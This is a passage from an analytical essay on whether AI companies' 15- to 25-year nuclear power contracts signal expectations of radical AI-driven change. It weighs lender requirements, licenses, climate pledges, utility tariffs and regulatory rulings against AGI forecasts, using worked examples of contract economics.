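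It also assumes that the last dollar invested breaks even. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that managers may be caught in a bubble, as they were when they laid too much optical fiber in the late 1990s, or that each company may be spending as if it will win a race only one can win. To check the second possibility, they repeat the calculation for each company on its own. The implied jump is still large, ranging from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle, but a bubble would inflate all of these figures. They also had to estimate the 2027 spending, which is 44 percent of the total, because none of the five companies had given official guidance for that year.

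The companies' individual figures don't match what their leaders say about AGI. Microsoft, whose chief executive doesn't expect AGI soon, has a higher figure (3.6) than Alphabet (3.1), whose laboratory chief expects it within three years. In 2025 Cahn sorted the companies differently, with Microsoft and Amazon concentrating on getting customers to use AI and Oracle and Meta committing fully to AGI. The figures for Oracle and Amazon fit that division, but Meta's, at 2.5, is well below Microsoft's. If total investment is a poor guide to which companies expect AGI, a few power contracts are unlikely to be a better one.

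### Surplus power and broken contracts

Radical change could leave a company with a bad contract even if the company used more electricity than ever. If AI researchers invented a much cheaper source of energy, a company might use ten times as much power as it does today and still overpay for every megawatt-hour it had bought in advance. The scarcity argument depends on high prices, and high demand keeps prices high only while supply is slow to respond. Binder calculates that generation would take six years to quadruple, which suggests that supply would be slow to respond, but the calculation deliberately assumes no new technology.

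Better software could do similar damage by letting the same work run on fewer chips. The buyer has less reason to worry about this, because users have so far responded to cheaper AI by using much more of it.

Government action is harder to plan for. In *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a recommendation, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes how they would enforce the deal, with chip factories selling only to licensed customers and inspectors tracing existing chips to their data centers. A company that lost its license could be left with 15 years of power and nothing to run on it. It would probably find a buyer for the electricity, because the economy in this scenario still roughly doubles every year, according to Rodriguez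 and Cox. But fear of radical change, as well as the change itself, could make a particular contract useless to the company that signed it.

A 2026 contract might not hold in a transformed economy. If the price of power tripled, the generator would have a strong incentive to look for a way out, and a government facing shortages might ration electricity or take control of the plants. This is a serious problem for the scarcity argument, because the contract would fail in the circumstances that were supposed to make it valuable. It may even help the argument that later years carry little weight, since an obligation that nobody enforces costs the buyer nothing.

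But a buyer would be unwise to count on that, because commitments can last for many years after the forecasts behind them prove wrong. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists describes a US utility's bond disaster, caused partly by bad forecasts of electricity demand. The company took a decade to finalize the settlements.

### What would count against this reading

An argument that can explain any contract is suspect. If a short contract shows that a firm expects upheaval, and a long one shows that it expects scarcity or doesn't care about the 2040s, then no contract could show that the firm expects gradual progress.

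If later years weigh little, a firm expecting radical change is about as willing to sign as a gradualist. The likelihood ratio then falls towards 1, and the contract is little evidence of which view the firm holds. Only the scarcity argument could push the ratio below 1, which would make signing evidence that the firm expects radical change. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft seem to hold rather different views about AGI, but all three have signed long nuclear contracts, as one would expect if the ratio were close to 1.

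The two arguments do have implications for terms other than length. A buyer that gives little weight to later years should want low payments now and higher ones later, and should refuse to pay extra for power in the 2040s. The clearest evidence against the arguments would be a buyer that turned down a five-year contract for a longer one at a similar price, or agreed to pay more in the first few years to get cheaper power after 2035. Amazon's options to extend its Susquehanna contract beyond 2042 would be evidence of this kind if Amazon paid much for them, but the price is not public.

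A buyer that expects power to become scarce should insist on a fixed price for the whole term. If it agreed to pay the market rate from year six onward, it would give up the protection against rising prices that was supposed to justify the contract.

Outsiders rarely see prices, let alone the offers a buyer rejected, but they can see delivery dates. If a company could have had power in 2028 but chose to wait until 2035 for power at about the same price, that choice would be very hard to reconcile with a belief that the world will be transformed by 2030.

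## The case that contract length reflects lenders, regulators and climate pledges

Technology companies were already signing 20-year contracts for wind power in 2010, when hardly anyone in business expected AI to transform the economy within two decades. Both readings so far depend on the buyer having chosen the 20-year length. If it comes mostly from what generators, lenders and regulators ask for, it is weak evidence of what the buyer thinks of AI.

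### How a contract becomes a loan

A power plant's owner repays lenders from the cash left each year after running costs. Lenders want a margin of safety, so they set a minimum debt service coverage ratio, which is that cash divided by the year's loan payments.

Suppose a plant with a fixed-price contract has $100 million left each year and its lender insists on a ratio of 1.3. The plant can then pay at most 100 / 1.3 = $77 million a year on its debt. With level payments for n years at interest rate i, it can borrow

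loan = 77 × (1 − (1 + i)^−n) / i

Lenders usually want the contract to outlast the loan by a year or more, a margin they call the tail. If the plant breaks down and the borrower misses payments, the borrower can make them up from contracted revenue after the loan was due to end. Without a tail, those late payments would depend on the market price of electricity at the time.

The plant in the example could borrow the following amounts towards its $1 billion construction cost, assuming a two-year tail and 7 percent interest.

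| Contract length | Loan repaid over | Maximum loan | Developer's own money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 3 years | $202 million | $798 million |
| 15 years | 13 years | $643 million | $357 million |
| 20 years | 18 years | $774 million | $226 million |

These figures are invented, and a real lender might lend something against sales after the contract ends, on stricter terms. But they show why a developer would turn down a five-year contract, and why lenders' pressure for a longer one weakens as the contract gets longer. Going from five years to 15 adds $441 million to the loan, while going from 15 to 20 adds only $131 million. Lenders' requirements therefore explain why a contract isn't short better than they explain why it runs for 20 years instead of 15.

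Governments trying to get power plants built have proposed contracts of similar length. PJM, the grid operator for 13 states and Washington DC, normally pays plants to be available under one-year commitments. In January 2026 the White House's energy council and the governors of all 13 states urged it to hold a one-off auction offering new plants 15-year contracts, according to Power Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades*.

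This logic applies best to plants that don't exist yet. A running reactor is already built, and a large owner such as Constellation can borrow against the whole company. For running reactors, the operating license probably matters more. The US nuclear regulator first licenses a reactor for 40 years, then renews the license for up to 20 years at a time, so an owner deciding whether to renew has to consider roughly two decades of costs.

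As described earlier, the length of Meta's contract for the Clinton plant follows the plant's license extension. Amazon's Susquehanna contract ends in 2042, when the license for the plant's older reactor expires, so Amazon's options to extend may exist only in case the owner renews that license. Microsoft's contract does not fit this pattern, because it would end in about 2047 and Constellation wants to run the Three Mile Island reactor until at least 2054.

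Lenders' requirements explain why a developer asks for a 20-year contract, but only partly why a hyperscaler agrees to one, because a company with that much cash doesn't need the lenders. It could pay for part of a plant up front in return for a shorter contract, or buy the developer. Google's parent did something similar when it agreed to pay $4.75 billion for Intersect Power, which builds power plants alongside data centers. Owning a plant is an even longer commitment than a 20-year contract, although the owner can sell it.

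### What the same companies signed before the AI boom

In 2010 Google agreed to buy the output of a 114 MW wind farm in Iowa at a fixed price for 20 years. It couldn't use the electricity directly, so it resold the power on the regional market and kept the renewable energy certificates, which prove that electricity came from a renewable source. Google said it chose a long contract because that gave the developer the financial certainty to build more projects.

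The other hyperscalers signed similar contracts. Microsoft agreed in 2013 to buy power for 20 years from a 110 MW wind farm in Texas. Amazon signed for 13 years with a 150 MW wind farm in Indiana in 2015, and Facebook, now Meta, signed for 15 years with a group of Norwegian wind farms in 2018. These four contracts average 17 years.

Buyers with no stake in AI have signed contracts of similar length, so a long contract isn't necessarily a forecast about technology. George Washington University, American University and a hospital signed a 20-year contract in 2014 for 52 MW of solar power. Walmart signed a 10-year contract for more than half the output of a 200 MW wind farm in Texas.

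The lengths of six well-known deals, which are not a systematic sample, span EPA's usual range for renewable PPAs. A 20-year nuclear contract is at the long end of what these companies were already signing.

The comparison also roughly tests whether forecasts of radical change affect contract length. Forecasters now expect such change much sooner than they did in 2015. If their forecasts had much influence, contracts should have become shorter as buyers grew wary of the 2030s, or longer as buyers began to fear a power shortage. Contract length has not obviously changed in either direction. The two effects could have cancelled out, or electricity buyers may never have heard of the forecasts. In either case, the likelihood ratio for length alone should be close to 1.

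Companies that had long been comfortable with 20-year contracts are now signing contracts for much more electricity. Google's Iowa wind farm would produce perhaps 0.4 million MWh in a typical year, about a twentieth of what Microsoft's reactor could supply.

### What the climate pledges ask for

All four companies had made climate pledges before the AI boom. In 2019 Amazon promised net-zero emissions by 2040. The other three set targets for 2030 in 2020. Google promised to run on carbon-free energy every hour of the day, Meta promised to reach net zero across its whole supply chain, and Microsoft promised to remove more carbon than it emits. In 2021 Microsoft added a target to cover all of its electricity use, at all times, with zero-carbon purchases by 2030. The companies set these targets themselves, and no regulator penalizes them for missing one.

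The pledges encourage long contracts indirectly, though none of them mentions contract length. A company that wants credit for cutting emissions would like to show that its money got a plant built or kept one open, and that plant's owner will want a long contract for the reasons above. A pledge that covers every hour also favors reactors, because they run at night and in calm weather.

Climate pledges help explain why a company would choose a reactor over a gas plant, and perhaps why it would pay more. They explain the length of a 20-year contract much less well, because a company could meet a 2030 target with a contract that ended in 2035 and then decide what to buy next.

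A company that has pledged to match its electricity use has to buy more clean power if it expects its data centers to grow. The amount of power it contracts for is therefore a better guide than the length of the contracts to how much AI it expects to run, at least up to the pledge's target date.

### Minimum terms for large customers

Utilities want long commitments too. If a utility builds transmission lines for a data center that never opens, its other customers may have to pay for them. According to Power Magazine, by November 2025 there were 66 special tariffs and service rules for very large customers across 34 states, and regulators had approved 36 of them.

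AEP Ohio, the state's largest utility, has one of the best-documented tariffs. In March 2023 it stopped accepting new data centers while it studied how to serve an expected 30,000 MW of extra demand (law firm Vorys's *Public Utilities Commission of Ohio Authorizes Tariff*). In 2024 it proposed that data centers commit to 90 percent of their projected needs for 10 years (T&D World's *AEP, PUCO Staff Agree on Data Center Rate Plan*). Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others countered with what AEP described as a 75 percent minimum. The state regulator sided with a settlement between the utility and consumer groups and others, and ordered the new tariff on July 9, 2025 (PUCO 2025). The tariff took effect that summer.

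The tariff applies to new loads above 25 MW. A data center gets up to four years to reach its full demand and must then stay for at least eight more. Depending on its size, it pays each month for up to 85 percent of the capacity it has reserved, even if it uses less. The previous maximum was 65 percent.

Starting five years after the build-up ends, a customer can leave early by paying three years of minimum charges. A customer on the shortest permitted contract has three years left at that point, so leaving costs as much as staying. Leaving early saves money only on longer contracts.

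Customers must also put up collateral equal to half their minimum charges unless they meet strict credit standards, according to New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts 'right-sized load' as data center pipeline shrinks further*. Smaller developers will find this harder than Amazon or Microsoft will.

When the tariff took effect, developers asked for formal studies of 13,023 MW at 36 sites. By February 2026 they had signed for 5,642 MW, less than a fifth of the original 30,000 MW. In E&E News' *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs*, an AEP Ohio director credited the new rules with separating real projects from "tire kickers". Manufacturers and other heavy users of electricity are challenging the tariff in the Ohio Supreme Court and question whether the initial 30,000 MW figure was sound (Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working*).

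The drop is a poor measure of how many companies doubt that AI demand will last, because many of the missing projects were probably never going to happen. It does show that developers can walk away from a long commitment when the terms are costly, and that some 5,600 MW of projects went ahead anyway. A site connected in 2030 that took the full four years to build up would owe minimum charges until 2042.

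The technology companies had also argued for shorter contracts in Ohio. That is weak evidence of how long they expect demand to last, since any customer would rather owe less for less time. Twelve years is the minimum for a site that needs the full build-up period, so only a longer commitment would be evidence of what the buyer wanted.

The tariff also doesn't require a data center to sign a PPA, let alone a 20-year one with a reactor. AEP says the minimum charges cover the infrastructure that brings electricity to the site. The data center still has to get the electricity separately. At most, owing grid charges into the 2040s gives a company one more reason to fix its power price for the same period.

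### The pledge to supply their own power

Electricity bills have made data centers a political problem, especially in PJM. The price PJM pays plants for being available rose 833 percent between the 2024–25 and 2025–26 delivery years, and another 22 percent the year after. Under its rules, PJM cannot charge data centers for the increase they cause, because all customers in a zone pay the same price.

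On March 4, 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House. They agreed to build, bring or buy new generation for their data centers and to pay for the grid upgrades. They also agreed to negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, and to pay those rates "whether they use the electricity or not", according to the fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026).

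That last promise resembles a take-or-pay clause, and it would make a wrong forecast more expensive for the buyer. But the pledge is voluntary, and Power Magazine found no enforcement mechanism, no independent audits and no agreed method for deciding whether a company has paid enough. The fact sheet also sets no minimum number of years, so each company negotiates the length of its commitment with a utility.

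The pledge also specifies new generation. On a plain reading, a contract for a reactor that is already running wouldn't count, except for any capacity the buyer's money adds. This rules out the pledge as an explanation for much of the power hyperscalers have bought from existing plants.

Some of the signers had already begun offering long commitments on their own. Google opposed AEP Ohio's terms in 2024, but in early 2025 it adopted a framework that has large customers sign binding long-term contracts with guaranteed minimum payments and collateral. Amazon has accepted minimum charges and multi-year commitments in several states. These companies want permission to build quickly in places where voters worry about their power bills, and a long commitment may be a condition of getting it. A company could accept that condition regardless of how much demand it expected in the 2040s.

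### The federal decision on PJM

In August 2026 PJM proposed a rule that favored new data centers with their own power supply. It asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees wholesale electricity markets, to let it cut power to some new data centers before other customers during a shortage. The plan covered new loads of 50 MW or more that had not secured their own supply by June 1, 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *America's largest grid wants to cut power to new data centers first*. PJM would have compensated the data centers for each interruption.

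FERC rejected most of the plan on October 9, including the rules on bringing new capacity (Howland, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*, Utility Dive, 2026). The commissioners objected that federal law leaves retail electricity sales to the states (SEJ, *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers*, 2026). They also thought the plan might be discriminatory.

PJM returned in November with a proposal to study new data centers and new power plants in a single one-year review, according to Howland's *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (2026). The proposal would change how quickly projects connect. The rule that would have pushed data centers to bring their own power supply never took effect.

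Even if FERC had approved it, a data center could have complied without a 20-year contract by accepting the risk of being cut off. That might suit a company that can move some of its computing elsewhere for a few hours.

FERC approved only part of PJM's plan for the special auction for new plants, partly because of concerns over who would pay, and PJM postponed the auction (Howland's *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'* (2026)). Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies now think PJM might buy as little as 630 MW, down from a target of 6,800 MW, because utilities have lowered their forecasts of demand from large customers (Howland's *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (2026)). If forecasts for the next few years can fall that far within months, a buyer has little reason to base a contract on a utility's projection for 2045.

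Timing is the biggest problem for the regulatory explanation. The Three Mile Island and Clinton contracts came before Ohio's regulator approved the tariff, and Meta's deal with Vistra came two months before the White House pledge. The companies may have expected tougher rules, since AEP Ohio filed its first proposal in May 2024. But no rule described here required any of these contracts, and signing a 20-year contract with an existing reactor would be an odd way to prepare for rules that call for new plants. Lenders, licenses and climate pledges were already in place and are better explanations.

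### Nobody made them buy this much

Outside pressure can explain the form of a contract, such as a 20-year term that a lender insists on, but not why Meta wanted the power or how much it bought. Each company could have bought less, met its climate target with cheaper wind and solar contracts, or built fewer data centers.

Companies sometimes decide against more power. In March 2026, Bloomberg reported that Oracle and OpenAI had dropped a plan to expand the Abilene campus from 1.2 GW to 2 GW, citing complications with financing and OpenAI's changing forecasts of its demand. Meta was soon in talks to lease the expansion site.

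The volumes are therefore more informative than the contract lengths. Meta's nuclear deals of January 2026 could provide 6.6 GW by 2035, about 58 times the capacity of Google's first wind farm. Microsoft says it has contracted for 7.9 GW of new supply on the grid that covers much of the Midwest, more than double what it currently uses there. A pledge to match current consumption can't explain buying twice that amount. Microsoft must expect its electricity use to grow a great deal, or at least want to be ready in case it does.

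But gradualists expect growth too, so volume has the weakness described earlier. It is also mainly evidence of expected demand in the years just after delivery begins. A company that needs 2 GW in 2032 and can get it only on a 20-year contract will sign for 2 GW whether it expects to need 1 GW or 50 GW in 2045.

If outsiders could see contract prices, the amount a buyer pays for extra years might show how long it expects demand to last. Paying more than the market rate for nuclear power is not enough evidence by itself, because part of the premium buys clean electricity around the clock, which the climate pledges call for. Suppose an owner offers a reactor's output at $80 per MWh for 12 years or $78 for 20. A buyer could take the longer contract just for the discount. But if the owner wanted $80 for 12 years and $90 for 20, a buyer that chose 20 would be paying extra for power in the 2040s,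 and neither the lenders nor a climate target for 2030 would explain that choice.

Lenders, regulators and climate pledges can more easily explain the length of a contract than a buyer's willingness to back a new plant. A buyer that supports an unbuilt reactor has to wait for its power and may have to share the risk that the plant is finished late or never. Lenders' requirements explain why such a plant needs a committed customer, but not why a hyperscaler volunteers to be that customer when it could buy other power sooner.

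The White House pledge has made this evidence harder to interpret, because a company that backs a new plant after March 2026 may be doing so partly to keep a political promise. Meta's agreements with TerraPower and Oklo came two months earlier, so the pledge is less likely to explain them, although Meta still had its climate target to meet.

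## How firmly buyers are bound at Three Mile Island and other existing reactors

Microsoft's contract at Three Mile Island lasts 20 years, and people who say AI companies are planning for the 2040s often cite it. But the reactor hasn't restarted yet, its owner has so far asked for permission to run it only until 2034, and neither company has said what it would cost Microsoft to leave.

### The restart

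Three Mile Island has two reactors. Unit 2 has been out of service since its accident in 1979. Unit 1, which was down for refueling at the time, did not restart until 1985. It ran until September 20, 2019, when its owner closed it for economic reasons with more than 14 years left on its license. Unit 1 had run at full output 96 percent of the time in its last year, so it closed because of the price of electricity rather than the condition of the plant.

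Five years to the day after the closure, Constellation (2024) announced that Microsoft would buy power from the reactor for 20 years. Constellation renamed the 835 MW plant the Crane Clean Energy Center and expected it to be running in 2028.

The restart should cost about $1.6 billion, according to Energy Central. Constellation has to restore the turbine, the generator, the main transformer, and the cooling and control systems. In 2025 the US Department of Energy closed a $1 billion loan for the project, enough to cover more than 60 percent of that cost.

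Some reactors have restarted after long outages, but no commercial reactor is known to have generated electricity again after its owner began decommissioning it, according to ABC News' *US reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing demand, power data centers* (2026). The US government is lending up to $4.4 billion for three attempts to do this, at Three Mile Island, Palisades in Michigan and Duane Arnold in Iowa. The Palisades loan was approved in 2024, but the plant had not resumed generating by mid-October 2026.

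Todd Allen, a nuclear engineer at the University of Michigan, told the Associated Press that a restart involves a lot to keep track of but is relatively straightforward. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists said the owners aren't spending enough on safety, since these plants were designed for the natural disasters of several decades ago.

For a while, connecting to the grid looked like a bigger obstacle than restarting the reactor. PJM gave the plant accelerated approval to connect, and Constellation's *One Year Later* credits that approval for moving the restart up to 2027. But PJM also found that the transmission upgrades needed to carry the reactor's full output might not be finished until after 2030. In spring 2026, Reuters reported on a PJM analysis suggesting that the plant might not be connected until 2031, according to Nuclear News' *Constellation seeks FERC help with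 Crane restart* (2026). Constellation's chief executive, Joe Dominguez, insisted that the target was still 2027.

To get around the problem, Constellation sought to transfer grid rights to the reactor from Eddystone, a gas- and oil-burning plant it owns in Pennsylvania. Two of Eddystone's units, of 380 MW each, had been due to close in 2025, but federal emergency orders kept them open. Each unit held capacity interconnection rights, which let a plant take part in the market where PJM pays generators to be available. Constellation argued that the old units could keep running without these rights and asked FERC, the federal energy regulator, for a waiver to allow the transfer.

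FERC approved Constellation's waiver request on June 1, 2026. The commission found that the transfer could allow the reactor to be fully operational before the end of 2030, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026). The transferred rights amount to 760 MW, or 91 percent of the reactor's capacity. Nuclear News' *FERC approves Constellation waiver request on Crane restart* (2026) reported that a refusal wouldn't have stopped the restart but could have limited how much power the plant delivered at first.

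In September 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) finished its environmental review and found no significant impact. Constellation said then that the project was ahead of schedule, and Dominguez had told investors in August to expect a restart in the second half of 2027. The reactor still needed the NRC's permission to operate.

### What Microsoft has committed to

Constellation has requested permission to run the reactor only until April 19, 2034, when its old license was due to expire, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026). If the reactor restarts in late 2027, that permission would cover less than seven years of a 20-year contract. Constellation plans to apply separately for an extension to 2054.

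Constellation will probably get the license renewal. In December 2025 the NRC renewed the licenses of two of the company's Illinois plants, Clinton and Dresden, for 20 years each (Constellation, 2025). But roughly the last 13 years of Microsoft's contract still depend on an approval that Constellation doesn't have. Microsoft doesn't control that decision, so it can't use the license to get out of the contract if its plans change.

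The companies have disclosed the buyer, the plant, its approximate capacity, the length of the contract and what Microsoft wants the power for. They have not disclosed the price or whether Microsoft must pay for power it can't use. They also have not said whether Microsoft could resell the power, transfer the contract to another company, or end the contract if the restart came too late.

Microsoft probably owes very little until the reactor runs. If Constellation carries the risk of getting the plant ready, as the seller does in an ordinary PPA, a failed restart would cost Constellation and its federal lender a great deal of money, while Microsoft would mainly lose the time it had spent waiting. Microsoft still made a real commitment when it signed in 2024, since it presumably couldn't cancel just because its view of AI changed before the restart.

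The contract doesn't depend on any one data center either. Microsoft said it would use the purchase to help match the electricity its data centers consume in PJM with carbon-free power. It could close a site in Virginia and count the reactor's output against a new one in Ohio. Microsoft would have no use for the contract only if it shrank its data center operations across the region.

### The other main contracts

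Hyperscalers have signed for about 10 GW more from reactors that already exist.

| Buyer and seller | Plant | Power | Length | First delivery | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Constellation | Clinton, Illinois | 1,121 MW | 20 years | June 2027 | Existing, with a 30 MW uprate |
| Amazon, Talen | Susquehanna, Pennsylvania | 1,920 MW | Until 2042 | Builds up to the full amount by 2032 | Existing |
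| Google, NextEra | Duane Arnold, Iowa | Up to 615 MW | 25 years | Early 2029 | Restart |
| Meta, Vistra | Three plants in Ohio and Pennsylvania | 2,600 MW | 20 years | Late 2026, with uprates until 2034 | Existing, with 433 MW of uprates |
| Amazon, Constellation | Calvert Cliffs, Maryland | 190 MW | 20 years | Once the upgrades are finished | Uprate |
| Google, Constellation | 11 reactors in PJM | 890 MW | 20 years | As the upgrades are finished | Uprate |
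| Google, Constellation | Running reactors in PJM | 2,700 MW | 15 years | No construction needed | Existing |

An uprate is an upgrade that lets a reactor produce more power. Restarts and uprates, including Microsoft's contract, account for about 3 GW of the total. The other 8 GW or so comes from reactors that were already supplying the grid.

Dominguez has called existing plants the "bedrock" of the early data economy because data centers do not have to wait for new ones, according to Nuclear News' *Second-quarter updates from Constellation* (2026). Yet the contracts that Constellation signed in the second quarter of 2026, for about 920 MW, start between 2029 and 2032, even though nearly all of that power will come from reactors that are already running.

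A contract that starts in 2032 at a running reactor is poor evidence that the buyer is in no hurry for power. The reactor already feeds the grid, and the contract mainly changes who pays for its output and at what price. A data center can open in 2028, buy electricity from the market, and start paying the contract price four years later. The owner may also have sold the earlier output to somebody else. If the reactor is still unbuilt, a late start means that the power doesn't exist until then.

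Constellation is the seller in four of the seven deals, so the contracts are also not fully independent evidence. If it offers every customer roughly the same terms, its 20-year contracts may reflect what Constellation prefers rather than what four technology companies expect.

### Fifteen years for old power, twenty for new

On the same day in October 2026, Google committed to buying extra power from uprates at Constellation's reactors for 20 years and power from reactors already running for 15 years. Enerdata's *Google contracts 3.6 GW of power from Constellation Energy's nuclear fleet (US)* (2026) puts the combined total at nearly 3.6 GW. Google's expectations about AI can't easily explain the five-year difference, since they were the same for both commitments.

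The cost of the upgrades better explains the contract's length. Constellation's *Powering America's Clean and Reliable Energy Future* describes investments in new equipment at reactors in Illinois, Pennsylvania and New Jersey. *Google, Constellation strike 20-year nuclear power deal* (Knapp, 2026) identifies one of the sites as the Salem plant in New Jersey. Canary Media's *Constellation and Google go in on nuclear uprates* values the 890 MW deal at $4.3 billion. If that is the cost of the work, it comes to about $4.8 million per MW, two and a half times the cost per MW of restarting Three Mile Island. Having to spend that much first would give Constellation good reason to want a longer commitment from its customer.

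Amazon's 20-year agreement at Calvert Cliffs, signed less than a week earlier, fits the same pattern. It supports expanding the plant, which Mirza (2026), in *Amazon, Constellation sign 20-year PPA to expand Maryland nuclear plant*, lists at 1,790 MW, by about a tenth. Walton (2026), in *Constellation, Google strike 890-MW nuclear deal in PJM*, reports that the Google and Amazon contracts together support almost 1.1 GW of expansions. Later that month the Department of Energy offered Constellation a conditional loan of up to $5 billion for 1.1 GW of uprates at eight plants, according to Sonal Patel (2026) in *DOE Offers Constellation Up to $5B Loan*. The timing suggests that the contracts helped make the projects financeable, as lenders normally expect a PPA to do.

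Google took 15 years of power from reactors that need no new equipment, a length that construction costs can't explain. Constellation could have sold that output a few years at a time, so this part of the deal is better evidence that Google wants power in the late 2030s. But it isn't clear who chose the length. Google might have preferred ten years and accepted 15 to get the power at all, or it might have asked for 20 and found that Constellation wanted to be free to sell at a higher price sooner.

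Walmart's contract also suggests that a 15-year term isn't a forecast about AI. In June 2026, Walmart agreed to buy 176 MW from the Dresden plant in two 15-year blocks, starting in 2029 and 2030, mainly for a high-tech distribution center in Illinois, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Constellation, Walmart sign PPA for Dresden*. The retailer accepted about the same contract length as Google and a wait of three or four years for the power.

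All the contracts Constellation signed that quarter last between 15 and 20 years. Fifteen years may be close to the shortest term it offers for power from its reactors. In that case, a company that expects radical change would sign for the same length as one that doesn't.

### What Meta is buying at Clinton

Published accounts of Meta's contract for the Clinton plant differ on what Meta is buying. KTVU's *Meta inks nuclear power deal with Constellation Energy* reported that Meta would buy the plant's entire output from June 2027. Largue (2025), in *Constellation signs nuclear PPA with Meta to support AI ambitions*, described a purchase of 1,121 MW of nuclear energy. But the law firm Foley & Lardner's *Constellation and Meta PPA* explains that Meta is buying the plant's clean energy attributes rather than the electricity itself.

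These attributes are the nuclear equivalent of renewable energy certificates, and the owner can sell them separately from the electricity. Power Technology also says that the purchase is for attributes and that Clinton will continue to supply the local grid.

The lawyers' description fits the plant's history. Clinton was heading for closure until Illinois created zero-emission credits, which support the plant until mid-2027. Meta's contract starts that June, so Meta is taking over a subsidy that the state's electricity customers have been paying. The reactor continues to serve central and southern Illinois.

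So in practice, Clinton doesn't depend on any data center staying open. If Meta closed every building it owned in Illinois, the reactor would still run and customers would still buy its electricity. Meta would still owe whatever it had promised for the attributes.

A company that expects AI to make electricity scarce should want a fixed price for the electricity. If Meta is buying only clean-energy attributes at a fixed price, it gets no protection when power becomes expensive, and Constellation keeps the gain. Meta's climate target, or its wish to be seen supporting the power supply, would then explain the purchase better than fear of a shortage. This depends on how the contract sets the price, which neither company has disclosed. Meta could be paying a top-up that shrinks when the market price rises, which would work much more like a financial power purchase agreement.

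Meta also took a risk on the license, because when it signed in June 2025, the NRC had not yet agreed to let Clinton run past 2027. Six months later, the NRC renewed the license through 2047. The companies haven't said what Meta would have owed if the NRC had refused.

### What Talen disclosed about Amazon

Hyperscalers have little reason to describe their power contracts in securities filings. US rules require a listed company to file contracts that its business substantially depends on, and allow it to black out sensitive terms. A reactor's output is a small expense for Microsoft or Amazon. Talen, which owns most of the Susquehanna plant, has told its investors more because its contract with Amazon is a large part of its business.

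Talen described an early version of the contract in March 2024, when it sold Amazon a data center campus next to the plant. Amazon could eventually take 960 MW there. Its minimum commitments rose in steps of 120 MW over several years, and it had a one-time option to cap them at 480 MW. It also had two options to extend the contract by ten years, both tied to renewal of the plant's licenses.

The cap is the most revealing term any of these sellers has disclosed. Amazon kept the right to stop at half of the 960 MW that the headline suggested it had committed to, and it could watch demand for a few years before deciding. A company certain that it would need all the power for decades would have had little use for this option, although it might have accepted it if Talen offered it cheaply.

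The 2024 extensions were linked to the plant's licenses, which makes it more likely that Amazon's current options to extend beyond 2042 also reflect the license dates, at least as much as they reflect Amazon's expectations of demand in the 2040s.

Amazon and Talen replaced that contract in June 2025, after FERC rejected a plan to send more power directly from the plant to the campus. They doubled the amount to 1,920 MW and arranged to deliver it over the grid, even though the rejection could have given either company a reason to leave. Talen also said it could supply other Amazon sites in Pennsylvania, so Amazon would still have a use for the electricity if it closed the original campus.

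The new contract runs for 17 years, but Amazon is committed to only ten years of any capacity it starts taking in 2032. If deliveries grew evenly from mid-2025 to mid-2032 and then stayed at the maximum for ten years, Amazon would receive as much electricity as it would from 13.5 years at full volume.

This structure suits a buyer that expects its demand to grow but is unsure how long that demand will last. But it delivers most of the power in the 2030s, so it is a strange choice for a buyer that expects to need electricity mainly before 2030.

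### If the buyer stops using the power

If a customer closes a data center, the reactor's owner will normally keep the reactor running and sell the electricity to somebody, because reactors are expensive to build and fairly cheap to run. What the buyer loses depends on the type of contract.

Suppose the buyer in the earlier example, with a contract price of $70 per MWh, has no use for any of the power. The market price could be $40 after a slump or $140 in a boom. For a contract that covers only attributes, assume a fixed price of $20 and no resale.

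| Type of contract | Result per MWh if the market price is $40 | Result per MWh if the market price is $140 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical, buyer may resell | Loses $30 | Gains $70 |
| Physical take-or-pay, no resale | Loses $70 | Loses $70 |
| Financial | Loses $30 | Gains $70 |
| Attributes only | Loses $20 | Loses $20 |

A right to resell the power matters most to a firm that expects radical change. If AI makes electricity scarce but leaves the firm without customers, the contract could become one of its most valuable assets with that right, but would be a pure loss without it.

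A right to end the contract early may be worth less than it seems. Power contracts often require a party that defaults or leaves to compensate the other for the difference between the contract price and the market price over the remaining years. With 12 years left, a contract price of $70 per MWh, a market price of $40 and a discount rate of 8 percent, the compensation would be about $226 for each MWh of annual output. A buyer that stayed and resold the power would expect to lose the same amount, so leaving under such a clause would settle the buyer's losses early without reducing them.

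Being able to transfer the contract could help more. A hyperscaler with too much power might hand it to a competitor with too little, much as Meta looked at taking over the Abilene expansion. But sellers usually want the new customer to be as creditworthy as the old one, and few companies are as safe as Microsoft. If demand for AI collapsed everywhere, all the hyperscalers would be looking for someone to take over their contracts at the same time. Other kinds of company will sign for nuclear power, as Walmart has, but Walmart bought 176 MW and the hyperscalers in these deals have signed for nearly 11,000 MW.

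How firmly a buyer is bound also depends on which legal entity signed. A parent company that guarantees the payments is liable for all of them, while a subsidiary without a guarantee might be able to default and lose only its own assets. A lender or plant owner would be careless to overlook this, so the hyperscalers have probably given guarantees or other security, but the public descriptions of these contracts don't show whether they have.

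### Who would refuse to sign

Little of the contracted power arrives before 2030. If Three Mile Island restarts in the second half of 2027, Microsoft will have received between 10 and 13 percent of its 20 years of power by the end of 2029. Meta will have received about 13 percent of its contracted power from Clinton. Google will have received less than a year of power under its 25-year contract at Duane Arnold, or at most 4 percent.

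A company that was sure its need for power would end before 2030 would expect to lose heavily on these contracts. With Microsoft's timing and the same invented prices, including $80 for short contracts, the long contract at $70 saves the buyer $10 per MWh over the first two and a quarter years. After that, the buyer loses $30 on each MWh it has to resell. Discounted at 8 percent, the losses are about 12 times the savings.

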